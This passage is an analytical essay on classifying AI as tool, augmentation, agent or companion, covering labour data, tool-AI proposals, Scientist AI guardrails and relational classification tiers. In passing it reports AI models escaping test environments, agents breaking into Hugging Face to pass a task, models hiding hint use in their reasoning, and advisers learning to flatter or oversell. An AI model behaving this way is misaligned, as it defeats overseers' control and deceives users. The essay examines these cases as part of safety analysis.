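He also argues that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If Daedalus had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. This argument holds for machines that only repeat existing tasks. But a machine that could do everything people do could also invent things, so the argument is much weaker for the most capable machines, which would threaten workers most.

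### When one worker's tool replaces another

A bulldozer, one of Brynjolfsson's examples of augmentation, makes its driver worth far more to an employer than someone with a shovel, but it also lets the driver do the work of many such people. Engelbart's computer did jobs that an architect in 1962 would have given to draughtsmen. Licklider lost some hours to teaching an assistant how to plot graphs, and a computer that plotted them would have augmented Licklider and left the assistant with less to do.

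Whether a whole occupation shrinks depends on demand. Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 documents a week, and software raises this to 20. If lower prices lead customers to order 1,400 documents a week instead of 1,000, the work needs only 70 translators. If customers order 3,000, it needs 150. Brynjolfsson gives jet engines as a real example of the second case. They let each pilot carry passengers much further, but so many more people flew that the number of pilots grew.

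An augmentation can weaken a worker's bargaining power even if she keeps her job. A navigation app helps a new taxi driver much more than one who has spent years learning the streets, and it makes the experienced driver easier to replace. By Brynjolfsson's own theory, a translator also loses bargaining power if she can no longer work without software that her employer owns, because the employer then controls an indispensable asset.

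He concedes that most technologies both augment and substitute, and that the outcome depends heavily on how people use them, so he prefers broad incentives to lists of approved technologies. This seems sensible, but a tax break for employing people would also reward the bank for employing its clerk.

### Counting automated and augmented use

Anthropic tries to measure the distinction in its Economic Index by sorting conversations with its Claude models. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) counts two patterns as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user asks for something and then for changes, such as a more casual tone. According to the January edition, augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, works on a task in several rounds or gets feedback.

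In November 2025, 52% of conversations on Claude.ai counted as augmentation and 45% as automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, PPC Land reports. Businesses that connect their own software to the models automate more, and Anthropic put automation at 77% of their uses in September 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

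Because these figures describe conversations rather than jobs, we can learn little from a rise from 52% to 53% about whether AI is extending workers or replacing them. If a nurse pastes in a leaflet and asks for a Polish version, the index counts this as automation, although her clinic might never have paid a translator. It counts a marketing manager's hour spent refining a plan with Claude as augmentation, even if she would once have hired a junior colleague to help.

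The index is better evidence that deployment matters. When people use Claude's chat and office products to write a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a post or article has a single human prompt.

For the June edition, Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job security. These users mostly resemble Engelbart's architect, who decides what to delegate, so their optimism is weaker evidence against the Turing Trap than it appears. Only 10% of them thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The respondents don't represent workers in general, and their guesses may be wrong.

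### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data give some support to the worry about juniors. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show a relative decline in employment of about 13% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks. This tests the distinction fairly directly, but it relied on the Economic Index and so is affected by the problems with how Anthropic sorts conversations. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the same economists put these young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers.

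Remote work is a rival explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are done at a computer, so people can often do them from home. Beginners learn a lot by watching colleagues and asking small questions, so a company whose senior staff are rarely in the office may prefer to hire people who need less teaching. Both explanations predict fewer young people in roughly the same jobs.

Researchers could separate the effects of AI and remote work by looking at jobs affected by only one of them, such as office work that AI can help with but that employees must do on site. If young people's employment has held up in those jobs, remote work is the better explanation. Both causes may also operate together, since a manager at home who can get a first draft from a chatbot in a minute has even less reason to train a beginner.

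### Approval in name only

An employer can keep its staff but stop using their judgement. Lee and colleagues describe an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker must answer for a decision that an AI system partly or wholly makes. The bankers they interviewed were in this position.

In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) propose six conditions for genuine augmentation. They apply these conditions to a whole workflow, including who checks the results and what happens when the system fails. Their example is a social survey in which an AI interviewer rephrases questions and chooses follow-ups. A researcher might use such an interviewer to ask 1,000 older people about loneliness.

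| Condition | Genuine augmentation | Approval in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | The time saved exceeds the time spent checking and repairing | Managers count interviews per hour and ignore the checking |
| Meaningful human control | The researcher inspects the interviews and can change the questions | She signs off a summary she can't trace to the answers |
| Accountability and recovery | A named person takes over if someone becomes distressed or the system fails | Staff assume that the supplier will deal with it |
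| Deepening learning | Junior researchers practise interpreting answers themselves | They accept the system's interpretations |
| Career pathways | Juniors can still join the team and rise to design surveys | The team stops hiring juniors |
| Job purpose | The researcher gets more time to work out what the answers mean | She spends her days clearing error messages |

The first condition is partly a matter of arithmetic. If each interview would have taken a person half an hour, the system saves 500 hours of interviewing. Checking each record for ten minutes takes about 167 hours, and if a fifth of the interviews need an hour of repairs each, the repairs take another 200. The team still saves about 133 hours. If checking takes twenty minutes per record instead, the team loses about 33 hours overall.

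Control is harder to judge from a timesheet. Suppose a man doesn't understand the question "How often do you feel lonely?" and the AI interviewer rephrases it as "How often are you alone?" He is alone all day but content, and the system records his answer as loneliness. The researcher could approve the final table without noticing the error. Wu and colleagues therefore want her to record the questions each person heard and compare them with the version the ethics board approved. They also suggest a pilot that compares the AI interviewer with a human one and with a fixed questionnaire.

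Survey researchers would delegate most where a qualified person can check the output, errors are reversible and the stakes are limited. The wording of a follow-up question often meets these conditions. Researchers still decide what the survey is for and how much weight to give each group's answers.

An assessor can check the first three conditions when the system starts work, but checking the others takes years. The routine tasks that are easiest to delegate are often the ones that teach beginners to recognise mistakes, so a team may pass at first and fail when its senior members retire. Wu and colleagues say researchers should do the initial coding of answers (sorting them into categories) themselves, partly because seeing the system's version first would influence them. They also allow the system to make a first pass. These recommendations are consistent only if the researchers code some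 answers before looking at the system's coding.

The framework came out of a workshop, and nobody has yet shown that jobs meeting its conditions turn out better. Assessors using it can also miss people who are no longer in the workflow. An AI interviewer might augment the researcher in all six ways while the human interviewers lose their jobs. An assessor would notice this under the career pathways condition only if they counted interviewing as an entry-level job.

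### Advantages that others must lack

Enhancement raises a sharper problem of fairness than other technologies do. A better memory is useful to someone who likes learning poems, however good everyone else's memory is. But part of its value may be *positional*, meaning that it depends on other people not having the same advantage, just as being tall helps someone see over a crowd only if the crowd is shorter.

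In a hypothetical case, two equally good students compete for one £10,000 scholarship. A drug that improves concentration costs £1,000, including the harm from its side effects, and a student who takes it will certainly beat one who doesn't. The table gives the first student's expected gain.

| | Her rival refuses the drug | Her rival takes it |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses it | £5,000 | £0 |
| She takes it | £9,000 | £4,000 |

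Each of the two candidates for the scholarship does £4,000 better by taking the drug, whatever the other does. If both take it, each can expect £4,000, which is £1,000 less than if both had refused. Nobody has forced either of them, but their consent means less than usual because they would lose the scholarship by refusing.

Defenders of enhancement, such as the philosopher Allen Buchanan, reply that many improvements also benefit other people. If the drug also helped the winner become a surgeon who made fewer mistakes, her patients would gain and the race would not be a pure waste. Literacy once gave a few people an advantage, and it became more valuable when nearly everyone could read. A regulator could therefore ask how much of an enhancement's benefit would remain if everybody had it. If most would remain, the main unfairness is that some people can't afford it, and the remedy is to make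 it cheaper. If most would disappear, cheaper access would only speed up the race, and a ban in competitions makes more sense.

Bans are harder to enforce for enhancements than for tools. An invigilator can collect phones at the door of an exam hall, but she can't collect a drug that a student has already swallowed or an implant in his head. She also has to make exceptions for students such as a boy with ADHD who needs a device to stay on task. Banning it for everyone would put him at a disadvantage to classmates who can concentrate without one.

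### Servants and companions

People may also give machines a place in social life, as helpers, carers or friends. Joanna Bryson argued against treating them as anything like equals in a 2010 chapter with the deliberately provocative title *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She meant that people should own robots as servants, and she insisted that no human should ever be in that position. Aristotle had classed slaves as instruments, a category Bryson wants to reserve for things.

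Bryson argues that because people design robots and choose their goals, we decide whether to build one to which we would owe anything, and she thinks we shouldn't. People who treat a robot as a person may give it time and affection they could have given to other people, and a manufacturer may find it easier to avoid responsibility for what the robot does. She wants designers to avoid creating such obligations, for instance by backing up whatever a robot has learned so that nobody needs to risk their life to save it from a fire.

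*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* reaches a similar conclusion by describing how people experience technology. Someone relates to a thing as an *instrument* when she uses it with skill and can understand how it works, as a pianist does with a piano. She relates to it as a *device* when she only wants its output, as most people do with central heating. In a *companion* relation, the technology stands in for another person or for the user herself, as a chatbot would if it wrote her letters to a grieving friend. These are kinds of relation, so the same car can be an instrument to the mechanic who restored it and a device to his passenger. The essay opposes treating AI as a companion, partly because its company requires no social skill or courtesy from the user.

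Other philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, disagree with this approach. They think a being's moral standing emerges from the relationships people have with it, and that people don't first establish what goes on inside it and then decide how to treat it. This describes how people often behave, but it is risky as a rule for machines, because a company could then improve its product's moral standing by making it more lovable.

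A more modest case for recognising these relationships depends only on the interests of the human. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its erotic features, and many users said they felt they had lost a partner. We can think the company owed them some warning without believing that the chatbot suffered. Its position resembled that of the company that stopped supporting its retinal implants, although the harm was of a different kind. The researcher Kate Darling has also suggested protecting some social robots from abuse, much as the law protects animals, partly because cruelty to something lifelike may make people crueller to each other.

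Bryson could accept many duties of this sort, since they are owed to people. Suppose a widower in a care home has grown fond of a talking robot. Bryson could agree that the staff shouldn't throw it away in front of him, and her opponents could agree that the home shouldn't use it as an excuse to limit visitors. They would disagree mainly about whether the home should have given him a machine designed to seem like a friend. If the building caught fire, he might go back for the robot. A backup would prevent this only if he believed the copy would be the same friend.

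## Rechecking the classification as a technology changes

Any classification describes a device at one time, in one setting and with particular users, so people need to know which changes should prompt them to recheck it. For example, a care home might buy a robot to carry trays and find a year later that a resident treats it as his closest friend, although nobody has altered the robot.

### Four ways to change class

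A software update can change a system's class without changing its interface. YouTube's recommendation system was first trained to predict which video a viewer would watch next. Its engineers later used reinforcement learning to train it to make whatever recommendations earned the most reward. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated) treats this as an agent replacing a tool. Both versions filled the page without asking for human approval, but on the causal test, the later system and its training together count as an agent.

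New permissions can also change a technology's classification, even without an update. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model only produced text. About two weeks later a programmer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it search the web and save files. Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating the same steps, but it chose its own next step towards a goal its user had typed in.

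Closer coupling with a user can change a tool into an augmentation, and sometimes into something else. In "advanced chess", a person and a computer play as a team. Branwen describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to several programs and won by choosing well among their suggestions, much as someone works with an extender. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. The programs improved throughout, so coupling explains only part of the change.

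A device can also acquire a new social role. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. She was using his demonstration as a confidant. ELIZA had not become more autonomous, so someone who sorted devices only by who acts would have missed the change in its role.

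An engineer decides to release an update and a user decides to grant a permission, so both changes happen on a specific date. Reliance and affection grow gradually, and people may not notice when they begin to matter.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Developers could try to stop AI from becoming an agent. The best-known proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that its staff assumed such an AI would be an agent.

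His model for an alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps:

1. Both calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity, given the available data.
2. A tool then explains A to its user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries out A.

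If programmers can separate the steps, they can always write the tool's version of the second one. Karnofsky thought the steps could be separated in nearly all modern software, so he wanted people to picture even artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a tool by default. He answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data by saying that it could take its data as fixed and recommend that its user collect more. He saw no reason to expect deception, because neither step tells the program to maximise anything in the world.

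Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the charity, replied that year that the word "explains" hides most of the difficulty. A chess program's reason for moving a pawn may be a search through billions of positions, and a biologist can't tell by looking at a DNA sequence that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. The machine must therefore select a few things to tell its user, and someone has to define what makes one selection better than another. He repeated a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine replies that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost.

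Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without suggesting it to the driver first.

The first widely used chatbots, a decade later, fitted Karnofsky's description well because they wrote answers and left people to act on them. But companies now also sell agents, which OpenAI defines, in a line quoted by Lassiter and Bent, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Karnofsky's two steps are also hard to find inside a neural network, which doesn't normally produce a list of scored actions for people to read. Developers can still limit a product to advice by giving it no means to act.

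Yudkowsky was right to worry about explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave reasoning models hints and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. He seems to have been less right in expecting designers to need a precise account of what users want, since language models learned from human writing to interpret ordinary requests fairly well.

### Whether agents win

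Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents on both cost and intelligence. The argument about cost relies on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a program takes nine seconds to propose a trade and a person takes one second to approve it, so the person accounts for 10% of the time. If engineers cut the program's share to a tenth of a second, the person accounts for 91%. A firm therefore gains more by removing the person as the software gets faster.

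The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult a database. It can also refrain from acting and behave like a tool whenever that works better, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

This assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when to refrain, and it may have to make serious mistakes to learn that. For Branwen, actions also include choices such as which part of a photograph to examine closely. A program can make those choices without trying to change anything outside itself.

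The prediction about cost has held up well. Anthropic decided to replace users' approval of each action with an automated check by default, as Branwen would have expected. The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, which is closer to how tools learn in Branwen's account, but developers then used reinforcement learning to make them better at mathematics, programming and using computers.

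*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further and claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This is good evidence of how resourceful a model can be once testers give it a goal and a means of acting, but weaker evidence that a product without a means of acting would become an agent.

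In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needed a general agent, arguing that customers want services, such as a translation or a design for an aircraft part. A translation system could draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but its job would end when the translation was finished. Other services could develop new services, so AI could accelerate AI research without any system rewriting itself. Drexler allowed for agents with limited tasks but thought the incentives to build general, self-transforming ones were "remarkably small".

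He expected people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as when to fire at an incoming missile, but to keep making strategic ones themselves. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a leader excellent options, and strategic decisions rarely have to be made within seconds.

Companies mostly sell AI for particular jobs, as Drexler predicted. He imagined general ability arising from many specialised services, but a single language model can now translate, write code and book flights, so building a general agent takes less extra work than he supposed. He also argued that optimisation would discourage activity outside a system's task because it wastes resources. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face had a very narrow task and put great effort into activity outside it to improve their chances of passing.

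### Prediction without a goal

More recent proposals try to build the absence of goals into the system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and wouldn't try to imitate or please people. It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could account for the data. An *inference machine* answers questions by weighing up those theories:

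P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help human researchers and as a guardrail that checks what AI agents propose to do. For example, suppose a coding agent wants to delete a folder. On one theory, which has a probability of 0.9, the folder holds temporary files and deleting it has a 1% chance of doing harm. On another, with a probability of 0.1, it holds the only copy of some customers' orders and the chance of harm is 60%. The overall chance is

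0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069

or about 7%. If the owner blocks anything above 2%, the folder is safe. A guardrail that relied only on the likelier theory would have reported 1% and let the agent delete it.

The separation from goals happens mainly in training, which rewards the system for probabilities that fit the data and not for what people do after reading its answers. The system would also treat human writing as something to explain. If a seller writes that a bridge is safe, the system would try to explain the fact that he wrote it, and one possible explanation is that he wanted the money. In principle, more computing power brings the system's estimates closer to the correct ones. A stronger Scientist AI should therefore be more trustworthy, whereas a stronger agent may just get better at evading its restrictions.

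The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a trained Scientist AI. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. In earlier theoretical work, he and others derived upper limits on the probability that an action will do harm, but those limits assume that the true theory is among the ones the system considers. A real system also couldn't go through every theory about the world, so it would have to approximate the sum over them and might leave out the theory under which an action is dangerous.

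### Two properties out of three

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes instead to stop developers from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He would still allow a driverless car that is autonomous and skilled, because it only drives, and a chatbot that is skilled at many things, if it waits for instructions.

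To enforce this, he proposes capping the computation used for AI at 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Below those caps, systems that combine more of the three properties would have to meet stricter safety requirements, and developers of systems with all three would face strict liability.

The weakness of this scheme is that autonomy is much easier to add than the other two properties. Turning a driving system into a general one would take a vast amount of new training, but Richards gave GPT-4 some autonomy with a short program. A regulator who approved a chatbot because it had only two of the properties would need to keep watching what people connected it to. Limits on computation also loosen as programmers learn to do more with the same amount.

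More basically, Bruiger doubts that a tool could have the abilities people want from AGI without being fully autonomous, and thinks any middle ground is probably narrow and unstable. Chatbots are some evidence against his doubt, since they can discuss almost any subject and do nothing between questions, but Auto-GPT makes his view of the middle ground more believable.

### Advice that steers, and tools that become parts

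A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who follow its answers. A navigation app can make traffic worse by sending each driver along the route that looks fastest for that driver. An adviser might also learn to manipulate people, for example by overselling a weaker medical treatment instead of describing a good one honestly.

| Advice | Benefit if the patient follows it | Chance that he follows it | Expected benefit |
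|---|---|---|---|
| Better treatment, described honestly | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Weaker treatment, oversold | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

If developers train the adviser on results, it will learn to oversell. Drexler suggests training it on the benefit *if the patient follows the advice*. The honest description then wins 10 to 8, and the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. This is a good answer to the technical problem, but he warns that customers may still prefer a more seductive adviser. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

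Selling only a tool also doesn't stop people from building an agent out of it. The tool may even recommend doing so. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks an AI for the best plan within her resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that asks it which of a hundred actions is most likely to make money, takes that action and asks again. A guardrail would help only if the program had to use it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off customers who do this, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download can't.

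### Classifying by relationships

If nobody can fix a system's class in advance, a regulator can at least plan to check it again. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose a classification designed for this. They score a system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions:

- **Cyber:** how far it processes information, keeps memories and makes decisions without human involvement.
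- **Physical:** how freely it senses, moves through and handles its surroundings.
- **Social:** how far it takes part in human relationships and institutions, including how much people depend on it.
- **Thinking:** how far it sets goals, plans ahead and adapts.

The scores measure what they call integration, which is more than presence. A robot arm is a physical object, but it gets a low physical score if it can't leave a small, fixed workspace. The pattern of scores puts a system in one of three tiers. ("CPST" stands for the four dimensions.)

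| Tier | Scores | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined Actor | Moderate or deep on one or two dimensions, minimal on social | Factory robot arm, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability for the manufacturer, safety certification and audits of the algorithms |
| Socially-Aware Interactor | At least moderate on three or more, including social | Companion robot, AI tutor | Makers and deployers owe a duty of care to the people affected, must disclose how the system adapts, what data it keeps and what its limits are, and must provide continuity of service; the system gets limited protection against arbitrary deactivation |
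| CPST-Integrated Agent | Deep on all four, with long-term goals of its own | Future AGI, autonomous city infrastructure | Qualified legal personhood, similar to a company's, with continuing oversight |

An assessor scores each dimension and gives priority to the social one. Any system with at least a moderate social score becomes a candidate for the middle tier, whatever its other scores. In borderline cases, the regulator, the manufacturer or deployer, and representatives of the people affected review the classification together. Manufacturers would first assess their own products, and independent auditors would then check how people actually use them.

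Ning and Ding propose reassessing a system after a major software update, after continued use beyond an initial period such as 12 months, or when users or others report that people's relationships with it have changed significantly. A system could move up or down a tier, and companies would get a grace period to meet new duties. Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the combined scores, and that attitudes to robots differ between cultures.

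### A cleaning robot that becomes a companion

Ning and Ding give the example of a home robot that is bought for cleaning but becomes an elderly person's main companion, with no change to its specifications. Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and lives alone, buys such a robot. It finds its own way around her flat and remembers the layout, so an assessor gives it moderate scores for cyber and physical integration and minimal scores for social and thinking integration, which makes it a Confined Actor.

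Within a few months Ruth says good morning to the robot, tells it about her day and turns down invitations so as not to leave it alone. After a year an auditor interviews her and raises the robot's social score to moderate. It now has moderate scores on three dimensions, including the social one, so its classification changes to Socially-Aware Interactor. By the definitions based on who acts, it has been an autonomous machine all along, because it chooses where to clean.

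The new tier helps Ruth because the company now has a duty not to cut her off suddenly if it plans to shut down the servers the robot needs. Another machine could clean the floor, but it wouldn't replace what she had lost.

However, a review after 12 months may come too late. Ning and Ding report that people form bonds with social robots within weeks, so Ruth could be unprotected for most of a year. She is also unlikely to report a change that makes her happy, though her daughter might if she visits.

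Protecting the robot itself from deactivation is harder to justify. Ning and Ding say the purpose is to protect people, but a duty owed directly to Ruth would do that without giving the robot any rights. Ruth could also waive that duty more easily. If she decided she had become too attached and wanted the robot gone, nobody would need to ask whether deactivating it was arbitrary.

The weight given to social integration causes larger problems elsewhere. A driverless lorry might score deep on cyber and physical integration, moderate on thinking and minimal on social. That would be too many high scores for a Confined Actor and too low a social score for the middle tier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would score highly on cyber and thinking but have little to do with people. That would make them Confined Actors, a tier whose key characteristic, according to Ning and Ding, is "bounded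 impact". Ning and Ding accept that systems such as trading algorithms may need different measures, but the problem seems to go beyond a few unusual cases, because some of the most dangerous systems may have no relationships with people at all.

It would be better to use the social score to decide what companies owe to people attached to a system, and a separate measure of autonomy and access to decide how closely someone must supervise it. This wouldn't change the proposal much, since Ning and Ding already intend their tiers to add to existing rules on safety and risk.

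The list of triggers also omits new permissions. Suppose that in the third month Ruth's son connects the robot to her front door, so it can let the carer in, and to her bank card, so it can order cleaning supplies. The robot can now open her door to strangers and spend her money. But none of the three triggers applies, because he hasn't updated its software, the first year isn't over, and Ruth feels the same about it as she did the week before.
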